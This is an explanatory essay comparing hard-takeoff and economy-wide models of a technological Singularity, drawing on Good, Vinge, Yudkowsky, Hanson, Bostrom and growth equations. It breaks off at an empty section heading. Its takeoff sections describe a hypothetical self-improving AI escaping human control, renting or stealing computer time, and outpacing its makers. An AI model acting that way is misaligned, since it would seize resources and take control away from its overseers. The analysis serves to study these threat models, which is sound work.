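# Hard takeoff or global process: does a single self-improving mind determine the shape of the Singularity?

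## What are the two pictures of the Singularity, and how do they differ?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence, or economic growth driven by it, transforms the human world. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and science-fiction writers have argued about it since the early 1990s, often with different events in mind. Two pictures dominate. In a hard takeoff, one AI learns to improve itself, passes human level and within hours or days surpasses every other mind and institution on Earth. In the global-process model, change speeds up across many firms, machines and people at once, much as an economy grows, and no single actor causes it.

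Which picture is closer to the truth matters because it affects who, if anyone, controls the future. If one mind far outpaces the rest, its goals determine the future, and perhaps so do the choices of the few people who built it. If the change is spread across a whole economy, no group that small has as much control, and perhaps nobody does.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

Both pictures draw on an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and he thought human survival depended on building one early. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and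 leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument leaves open how fast machines would improve and how many there would be. The next machine might take an afternoon or ten years to design, and the ultraintelligent machine could be the only one of its kind or one of thousands on sale.

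Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had imagined engineers starting with a machine about as bright as a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times more, and one to match a baby Newton only a little more again. The engineers would teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. From there he expected "an explosive development in science", with medicine making giant strides every month. He wanted there to be only one such oracle in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, the two would presumably decide to merge, which Good thought a possible route to world government. He guessed the date would be 1978.

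The word "singularity" has a separate history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology accelerating toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word its modern sense by tying it to the use of technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

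Vinge listed four ways the Singularity could come about. A computer could become superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces could bind people and computers so closely that the users count as superhuman. Biologists could improve the human intellect directly. Only the first looks much like one mind in one laboratory. Yet Vinge described the event as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", set off by something that might surprise even the researchers involved.

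### Hard and soft takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), defined "hard takeoff" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design study for a benevolent AI. Its glossary describes a single mind going from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to "strong transhumanity or superintelligence over the course of days or hours".

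The same glossary defines seed AI as an AI designed to understand and improve itself, with each improvement helping it to find the next. Yudkowsky clearly thought the acceleration could begin inside one program without notice. One safeguard he proposed, a "controlled ascent" feature, would make the program save its state and stop if its improvement suddenly sped up. To illustrate the term "Friendly AI", he wrote that the first AI to undergo a hard takeoff "had better be a Friendly AI".

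In a 2005 talk, Vinge contrasted soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may never agree on when it started or finished. A hard takeoff has no obvious precursors and is over in a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours. Vinge saw reasons for hope in a soft takeoff. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and he could imagine it beginning with some innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race.

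A hundred hours roughly matches Yudkowsky's days or hours, but Vinge's contrast is only about duration and no longer involves a single mind. Later writers have also extended "hard" to transitions that take weeks or months. So when two people say they expect a hard takeoff, one may mean a short transition and the other a transition that one mind wins.

### The economy-wide view

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians email list, which was for enthusiasts of radical technology. Several of the commentators accepted that machines would surpass people but doubted that it would happen so quickly or that one machine could do so much alone.

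Hanson's own comment questioned the self-improvement loop. If an engineer could make itself 1% smarter, and adding another 1% never got harder, its intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. But people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the task may well get harder as the engineer gets better at it. Hanson pointed out that IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and that computer tools had made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing hardware's performance. He also argued that a one-time gain in thinking speed lowers some production costs once, so output jumps but need not grow any faster afterward than it did before.

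The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would need money and the cooperation of others, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organizations around it. Anders Sandberg argued that a small group can hardly get far ahead of everybody else in every area, because an advanced project needs specialists in many fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

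Nobody in 1998 had a self-improving AI to observe, so these are arguments by analogy. Hanson's examples come from human minds and from human engineers with better tools. Yudkowsky answered on the list that the human progress curve no longer applies once AIs influence the speed of progress. That reply has some force, but it doesn't address More's point about money and cooperation, which would hold however fast the machine could think.

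The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the Singularity to come from accelerating technological progress, without a single decisive machine. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) summarizes his argument, the "law of accelerating returns." In this account, technology continues biological evolution, and the best methods of one stage are used to build the next. As a process such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself increases. When one technique reaches its limits, as shrinking transistors eventually might, another replaces it. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their technology, so there would be no separate machine to outpace them.

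Change could also be fast under the economy-wide view. Hanson thinks past economies moved through a few distinct growth modes, each much faster than the last, and that another may come. Sandberg reports that in Hanson's model of an economy with machine intelligence, output doubles in months instead of years. Hanson's long disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about where the acceleration happens.

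### One word for both

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, from accelerating change to the mathematical case in which progress becomes infinite in finite time. The most important distinction here applies across all nine. He distinguished a local singularity, the "capability takeoff of an entity or small group", from a global one, a "broad evolution of the whole economy". He treated speed as a separate question and suggested measuring it against the timescales of computers, hardware development, human life, and history.

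The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Many writers have fitted curves to past population or economic output to see whether the world is heading for a singularity. These curves are relevant to global models, which assume that a large process is already under way. Sandberg doubts that they can support or refute an intelligence explosion, which could begin with a machine not covered by past data.

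Yudkowsky gave his own explanation of the confusion about the Singularity in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

- **Accelerating Change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that the curves are smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive.
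- **Event Horizon** is Vinge's. Minds smarter than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction and, on the strong claim, an absolutely unpredictable one.
- **Intelligence Explosion** belongs to Good and to Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. On the strong claim each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

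The core claims support one another, which is why people move so easily between them, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 is predicting what the Event Horizon school considers unpredictable. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the thinking, which the Intelligence Explosion school denies.

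Even the core claim of the intelligence explosion does not require a single mind. Yudkowsky's example in the post is people with brain-computer interfaces who use their augmented intelligence to design better interfaces, and there could be millions of such people. His later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section titled "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions."

### Speed, concentration and control

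The question of whether takeoff will be hard or soft combines three questions: how long the transition takes (speed), how much of the new capability ends up with one mind or project (concentration), and whether anyone steers the result (control).

Concentration depends heavily on locality, which is how far gains in capability stay with the mind or project that makes them. Locality is high when, for example, a laboratory discovers a better training method, keeps it secret and uses it to find the next one. Spillover, the passing of one project's gains to others through trade, publication, copying or leaks, reduces locality. Concentration also depends on speed, because speed changes how much advantage a lead gives. A six-month lead is a small advantage if the transition takes thirty years, but possibly an overwhelming one if it takes a week.

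*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), gives the extreme of concentration a name. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Good's oracle under the United Nations might well have qualified. Bostrom thought a singleton could follow from one agency's decisive lead in AI, but also from broad support that builds gradually as global problems get worse. The term therefore doesn't imply that the singleton formed quickly or that a machine is in charge.

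Speed and concentration can vary independently, as these cases show.

| Case | Example | Who might steer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and local | Yudkowsky's seed AI reaches superintelligence in days or hours | The AI, and its makers only if it has the goals they intended |
| Fast and global | Vinge's networked devices "wake up" together within days | Probably nobody |
| Slow and local | One state or firm builds a decisive lead over decades and stops rivals from catching up | The leader, with years in which others can object or resist |
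| Slow and global | More's Surge, with superintelligences working inside the existing economy | Governments and markets in part, or a world government if one forms |

The fast and global case was Vinge's favorite. When he ranked the possibilities during the 1998 debate, he put "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first, ahead of no Singularity at all. Damien Sullivan, writing on the same mailing list, took a more radical position in favor of the slow and global case. He argued that firms and markets already do what no single human mind can grasp, so the Singularity had happened or was in progress.

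A transition that looks like a soft takeoff in its early years might not end as one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, distinguishes the explosions by what AI has to improve. A software intelligence explosion needs only better software, and could in principle run inside one company's data centers. A "full-stack" explosion also needs better chip designs and more chip production, which involves factories and long delays. Forethought expects the broader kinds to start more gradually but thinks they could still become very fast.

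The boldest claim in this literature, that the first mind able to improve itself decides the outcome, combines all three questions. Yudkowsky states it tentatively, writing that the future of Earth-originating intelligence may depend on "the goals of the first mind smart enough to self-improve". For the claim to hold, self-improvement has to make one mind much more capable before others can match it. Most of the gains have to stay with that mind, and its goals have to persist as it rewrites itself. The claim could fail even if the transition were as quick as Yudkowsky expected in 2001, since a week-long takeoff might still involve thousands of machines with different owners and goals.

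## How could one mind improve itself far beyond everyone else?

One AI could leave everyone else behind only if its improvements to itself kept making further ones easier or quicker to find. In a series of blog posts in 2008, most of them part of his dispute with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that this could happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is the debate's slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

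### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky starts from optimization, by which he means hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. Someone who shuffled the parts of a car at random would almost never get anything that moves, but an engineer can find one of the few arrangements that work. Natural selection has no foresight, but it too arrives at designs that chance alone would almost never produce. Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as optimization that works efficiently across many fields. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, while a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

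He then distinguishes the process that optimizes from the things it produces. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but they did almost nothing to change how natural selection works. A few products did change it, such as sexual reproduction, which let selection act on new combinations of genes. Human history is similar. Writing and science improved the way people think, and discoveries led to more discoveries, so progress accelerated. But people still think with much the same brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky calls the unchanged part a "protected" level.

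A seed AI, able to rewrite its own code, would have no such protected level. If it found a better way to search for designs, it could use that method to search for the next improvement. People can do this only to a small extent, because someone who discovers a rule of good reasoning still has an ordinary brain, which will often break the rule.

Yudkowsky argues that optimizers have so far worked at a roughly constant rate within each era. A self-improving AI would apply more optimization to itself with every gain, which he describes as folding the graph in on itself. He therefore thinks history is a better guide to how much improvement a given amount of optimization produces than to how fast such an AI would progress.

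### Flat or explosive

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a bond to illustrate how improvements can feed further improvement. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount each year, so the total received rises in a straight line. An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets exponential growth. Yudkowsky expects an AI to close several loops like this at once. Its self-improvement should then either peter out, because improvements stop leading to further improvements, or explode. A middle course would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, and he thinks an AI is unlikely to pass through this "soft takeoff keyhole".

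Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, imagines human engineers who double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe these figures, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. But he thinks research would go much faster if researchers could use their results to improve their own minds.

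A simple equation covers all these cases:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is the AI's capability, t is time and c sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, p, measures how strongly present capability speeds further improvement. If capability starts at 1, the solution is I = e^(ct) when p is 1, and I = [1 + (1 − p)ct]^(1/(1 − p)) otherwise. The table gives an example of each kind of growth, with c set to 1 per year.

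| p | Capability after t years | Doubles after | Reaches 8 times after | Reaches 1,000 times after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 9.9 months | 3.7 years | 61 years |
| 1 | e^t | 8.3 months | 2.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 6 months | 10.5 months | just under 12 months |

When p is below 1, the AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When p is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so some limit would stop the growth first.

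The equation also shows a weakness in the keyhole argument, because growth can be explosive in the mathematical sense and still take a decade. With p at 1.1 and the same c, capability grows about a thousandfold in five years and becomes infinite after ten. With p at 2 and c ten times smaller, capability also becomes infinite after ten years.

Commenters on *Hard Takeoff* raised similar objections. One pointed out that the growth constant can take any value, so there is no natural line between fast and slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he admitted that he couldn't predict the curve. He replied that one can estimate the size of a target without predicting where a particular object will go. He argued that the timescales people find comfortable are a small part of the possible range, so an AI would probably miss them. But as the second commenter noted,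 people would do all the early work on the AI and supply its parts for some time afterward, which ties its pace to theirs, at least at first.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) with two quantities. Optimization power is the design effort going into the AI, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the AI's intelligence by one more unit. The AI's rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

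Suppose the AI does all the work on itself and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and the AI improves at a constant rate. If recalcitrance falls so that an AI twice as intelligent needs half the effort to gain the next unit of intelligence, p is 2.

Bostrom's numerical example assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the AI more intelligent, falls. The example begins when the AI contributes as much to its own design as the people working on it, who could have doubled its intelligence in 18 months without its help. As Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the first doubling takes 7.5 months. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Bostrom cites Moore's law as evidence that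 recalcitrance might fall this way, but Thorstad thinks Bostrom misread it.

### The reactor comparison

In 2013 Yudkowsky named the central unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability a mind gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Each neutron in Fermi's reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

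It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, and the pile needed them to sustain the chain reaction. If the neutrons released immediately had alone given the same multiplication factor, a condition engineers call "prompt critical", the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky compares delayed neutrons to improvements that take a long time to produce benefits, such as new chip factories. An AI that can rewrite its software, or rent or steal time on existing computers, benefits almost at once. In both cases the multiplication factor is constant, so growth is exponential, and only the cycle length differs. An AI could therefore take off very quickly even with p at 1, if its cycles were short enough.

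He describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", the easy discoveries have already been made, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs gradually take over more of the economy's mental work and growth speeds up over years. The third, an "intelligence explosion", is the only one in which a single AI's work on itself outweighs the rest of the world's contribution.

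### Evidence from hominid brains

Yudkowsky's main evidence that self-improvement wouldn't fizzle out is the evolution of the human brain. If each gain in intelligence had needed exponentially more effort than the last, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

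The growth of hominid brains also suggests that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking were worth little, a mutation that let the brain do the same work with less energy should lead it to shrink, freeing energy for something else, such as the immune system. Instead, hominid brains grew, much as people can spend more on light in total when lighting gets cheaper.

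Yudkowsky concludes that even a process as slow and blind as natural selection could keep making minds smarter without the task getting steeply harder. An AI that put more effort into improving itself as it became smarter should therefore improve faster and faster.

This evidence has problems, several of which Yudkowsky discusses. Selection for intelligence probably intensified as hominids came to depend more on their brains, which could hide diminishing returns. He answers that returns can't have diminished very far, because mutations with tiny benefits usually die out before they spread. Much of humanity's success may also come from crossing a single threshold, the ability to pass on knowledge through language, which an AI can't cross a second time. Yudkowsky doubts that we have crossed all such thresholds, since people still can't copy a skill from one brain to another or edit their own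 code.

That seems a reasonable guess, but hominids are one lineage and their record stops at the human level. They are good evidence that returns needn't collapse between ape and human, but much weaker evidence about minds above the human level, where most of the takeoff would have to happen.

### Spare hardware, speed and copies

An AI might also improve greatly without redesigning itself. *Hard Takeoff* argues that computer hardware has advanced far beyond the theory of AI, so the world is full of fast machines that nobody knows how to use for thinking. The first program that could use them well might improve suddenly just by spreading to more of them.

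It might also think faster. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky calculates that thought a million times faster than ours is physically possible, which would fit a year of thinking into 31 seconds. But he came to doubt that speed would be the main factor. In his informal ranking, adding more minds helps least, larger or faster minds help more, and better-designed minds help most.

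Copying would save an AI the years of education that each human expert needs. Yudkowsky thinks people combine their abilities badly. His example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence.

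Human inefficiency is important to Yudkowsky's case that one mind could outdo everyone else. By a crude count, all human brains together perform about 10^26 operations a second. But most people aren't scientists, and scientists spend much of their time on other things and have to explain their ideas to each other in words. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to the relevant problems. He is guessing how much computation good research needs and offers no measurement.

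### Harder ideas and slow steps

The philosopher Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that there is good evidence for the growth rates that are supposed to follow. Like Hanson in 1998, he expects the easiest improvements to come first, and he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. AIs doing research would still face the harder problems that remain. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

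Computer chips follow the same pattern. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double chip performance rose 18-fold. Bostrom's example treated the effort behind Moore's law as roughly constant, so Thorstad is right that the example misdescribes the history.

But the correction matters less than he suggests. Performance that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years, which dwarfs an 18-fold rise in difficulty. If research effort had grown in proportion to chip performance, as it might with AI researchers running on the chips, p would have been about 1.8. Diminishing returns push p below 1 only when each doubling of capability more than doubles the effort needed for the next. We need recent data to tell whether this is true of AI research, because the history of chips can't show it.

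Thorstad has a better argument against the assumption that faster chips bring proportionally better thinking. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought at most linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. The number of transistors on a chip grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If research ability also rises by only a fixed amount with each doubling of hardware, better hardware alone won't cause an explosion.

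But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. A fixed gap in chess ratings always means the same chance of winning, so a steady rise in rating multiplies a player's odds. Software can also improve when hardware doesn't. Yudkowsky points out that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue, on about a fifth of the computing power. Human programmers made that improvement, though, so it is evidence that better software was possible, not that a program could have found it alone.

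Bottlenecks could also slow self-improvement. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad sees no reason to expect all of these to become thousands of times faster overnight. Software has limits too. A comment on *Why AI may not foom* notes that a program already running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. Yudkowsky himself wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the first cascade of improvements would bring an AI close to the limits of its current hardware. How much the AI would gain depends on how inefficient its original design was.

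Yudkowsky responds to the argument about bottlenecks that a rational agent would put its effort into whatever was holding it back. He also observes that most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the main constraint, they would run it around the clock, as astronomers do with telescopes. This suggests that human thinking is often the bottleneck, but if thinking became faster, equipment would soon become the bottleneck.

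He expected an AI to get past slow factories by working out how proteins fold, ordering custom proteins by email and building molecular machinery from them. AlphaFold, a specialized program from Google DeepMind, largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, but no such machinery followed. Building it turned out to require much more than predicting structures, though a more general mind might do more with the same knowledge.

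### Many things improving together

Hanson objects that loops of mutual improvement are common and rarely lead to runaway growth. Better tools help people make other tools, which help improve the first ones. He imagined a company called UberTool that would keep improving its own tools in private until it could suddenly take over most industries. He argues that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that only three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

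The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted computer tools that would make his team better at building computer tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more big ideas would have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. When so many factors depend on each other, no single factor can improve much without the rest, and the usual result is the roughly exponential growth seen within each of Hanson's growth modes.

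Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's tools left the minds using them unchanged, so the loop was weak. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of his posts, proposes a way to measure such loops. Chip designers already use computers to design chips, so one can estimate how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018. If neither would make much difference, the human engineers are still doing the essential part. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know the answer for Intel.

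Hanson also tested the theory against history. If changes to the optimizer matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. But farming wasn't the result of writing, and he attributes industry more to networks of specialists than to the scientific way of thinking. An AI able to change its own design might not know which changes to make. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict growth rates. For instance, a new kind of wolf that hunts better but eats more can reduce the number of wolves. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect changes to the optimizer to speed up growth in the future if they hadn't reliably done so in the past. I. J. Good's original argument doesn't answer this question, and Yudkowsky's depends on the AI being unlike anything before it.

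The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall put numbers to the economic objection in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). He called many stories of overnight takeoff "circular" because they seem to assume superhuman ability at the start. Hall argued that an AI that had just reached human level would be like one more researcher in a field of about 30,000. It would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. Even if it became good at designing chips, Intel would be improving too, so the AI should keep buying from Intel.

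Hall also considered what would happen if all 30,000 researchers handed their jobs and salaries to AIs. If hardware and software both improved at the pace of Moore's law, the AIs would be doing the work of about 5 billion people ten years later. Hall regarded this growth rate, slightly more than a tripling every year, as an upper limit.

Hall's calculation keeps the pace of improvement constant while the research workforce grows more than 100,000-fold. This is right only if new discoveries get harder at exactly the rate needed to cancel the extra effort. Hall also argued that if programming were easy to automate, programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive. No such assistants existed in 2009, but AI now writes a great deal of code.

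The charge of circularity is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky thinks Good started with a more capable machine than necessary, one that surpasses people at everything, and that an AI with limited general intelligence but unusual skill at programming might be enough. He says he is very uncertain about the minimum. If he is right, Hall's comparison with a single human researcher fails, because an AI could be poor at most jobs and still be the best in the world at improving AI. Hall's advice to keep trading also depends on the best improvements being for sale.

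## How could an economy-wide process produce a Singularity with no single mind behind it?

When improvements are for sale, growth across a whole economy can lead to further growth. More people and better tools lead to more discoveries, which support more people and better tools. No one has to become smarter or own the process for this to happen. Economists have written equations for this process. Systems theorists and some AI researchers describe something similar in social terms, as many minds combining into a more capable whole.

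### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) treats two million years of human history as a few long eras of steady growth. Hanson took the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest ones with newer population figures, and fitted exponential curves to the combined series. In his preferred version, three curves were enough to fit the data.

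| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Output doubles every | Doublings of output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson thinks a new mode of growth starts in a small part of the economy, and that part keeps growing at its own faster rate until it makes up most of the total. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before they dominated. He tentatively suggests that the industrial mode began with networks of specialists who shared what they knew. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

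The model's date for industry is as late as 2020 because industry complemented farming instead of replacing it, which made the transition slow. The world was still in the middle of that transition when Hanson wrote, and this was how he reconciled a doubling time of 6.3 years with the actual figure of about 15. But growth hasn't sped up since. World output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

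If the next growth mode outpaced industry by as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Ten years later, Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum gave a range of a week to a month. It started from a doubling time of 15 years and past speedups of 60- to 250-fold, but those figures give three weeks to three months. The shorter range depends on the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world economy has never reached.

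Hanson calculates that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, economic output would be doubling every year within three years of the first visible break from the trend. It might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

Hanson's dates for the next transition are less certain than his growth rates. By his 2008 count, output doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so a new mode might already be overdue. But the growth of animal brains, which he treats as an earlier mode, lasted 16 doublings, and an industrial era with as many doublings would end around 2075. When he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, the estimated doubling time for industry barely changed, but the projected transition moved from 2020 to 2060.

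The three curves model the past, and the forecast of a next mode is based on two transitions, or three if the growth of brains counts. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

### More people, more ideas

Hanson's curves show when growth sped up but not why. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993, and Sandberg sets out the equations. Output, Y, depends on technology, A, and population, L:

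Y = Y₀(AL)^(1 − α), with α between 0 and 1

Because the exponent is below 1, twice as many people with the same technology produce less than twice as much. Kremer also assumes that the population always grows until output per person falls back to subsistence level. Better technology therefore increases the population but not output per person.

The second equation describes the growth of technology:

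dA/dt = BLA

Here B is a constant. Technology improves faster when there are more people to have ideas, and when there is more existing technology to build on. Since output per person stays fixed, the population's growth rate is always (1 − α)/α times the growth rate of technology, which is BL. So:

dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α]L²

Each doubling of the population now takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next two take 500 and 250, and the population becomes infinite after 2,000 years. The same equation describes a self-improving AI with a returns exponent of 2, except that here the growing quantity is the number of people. The people in Kremer's model don't become more intelligent, so growth can accelerate toward infinity at a finite date without a mind that improves itself.

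Kremer found that the population's growth rate was indeed roughly proportional to its size for most of history. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population data. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The actual population diverged from the curve around 1970, because people in richer societies had fewer children and more output no longer led to more people.

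Machines could restore the feedback loop. Sandberg describes an extension of the model in which research uses capital, such as equipment, as well as labor. Two exponents measure how strongly research capital and existing technology speed up discovery. If they add up to more than 1, growth becomes explosive even with a constant population.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff applied a similar loop to a single profession in 1985. In his model, people spend money on AIs that work as computer scientists, and computing power gets cheaper faster as the community of humans and AIs grows. Suppose computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years. If spending is enough to add AIs equal to the whole human community in the first year, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that spending, it still takes only about 21 years. The AIs could belong to any number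 of laboratories.

### Machines as workers

Most technologies improve only a small part of the economy. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson pointed out that manufacturing made up less than a tenth of US output, so even a revolution in manufacturing would have a limited effect on total growth. But wages accounted for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He concluded that a cheap substitute for human labor was the most likely cause of a new growth mode.

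Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, had already modeled such an economy. Machines make workers more valuable when they do a different part of the job, as when mass production raised the demand for car designers. But they can also replace workers. Hanson assumes that computers keep getting cheaper and take over human work when they cost less than people. The economy's steady growth rate, g, is:

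g = (a + αn + γc)/(1 − β − γ)

The rates a, n and c are the yearly rates at which general technology improves, the human population grows and computer prices fall. The weights α, β and γ measure how much human labor, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. Hanson sets a at 1% and n at 1.5%, and assumes computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 34.7%.

At first human labor has a weight of 0.25, capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. The formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year, which doubles output every 16 years. Once machines can do all human work, labor's weight passes to computers, which now have 0.27:

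g = (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%

Output in the model now doubles every 18 months. Computers get cheaper at the same rate as before, and no machine improves itself. Growth speeds up because computers do far more of the work, and factories can produce them much faster than families can raise new workers.

The result changes little if people keep some jobs. If customers insist on human service and human labor keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time rises only to 27 months. The result is much more sensitive to assumptions about technology. In a variation where technology improves with production experience, moving just one percentage point of weight from people to machines eliminates steady growth, and the economy accelerates without limit. Hanson preferred the simpler version because he wanted conservative estimates. The 45% figure therefore illustrates what follows from certain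 assumptions and is not a measurement of what AI will do.

In this model, computers take over one kind of job after another as they get cheaper, so there is also no date on which somebody invents machine intelligence. The shift could be quick, though. In one example, computers go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years. Wages first rise with the economy and later fall about as fast as computer prices, unless people place a high value on services that only humans can provide. People could still grow richer if they kept their share of the capital, which would depend on property rights and institutions.

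Hanson expected the first machine workers to be emulations, computer models of scanned human brains. That forecast looks poor now that language models do a growing amount of office work and no one has emulated a human brain. But his equations apply to any machines that can replace human labor.

### Broad automation and its bottlenecks

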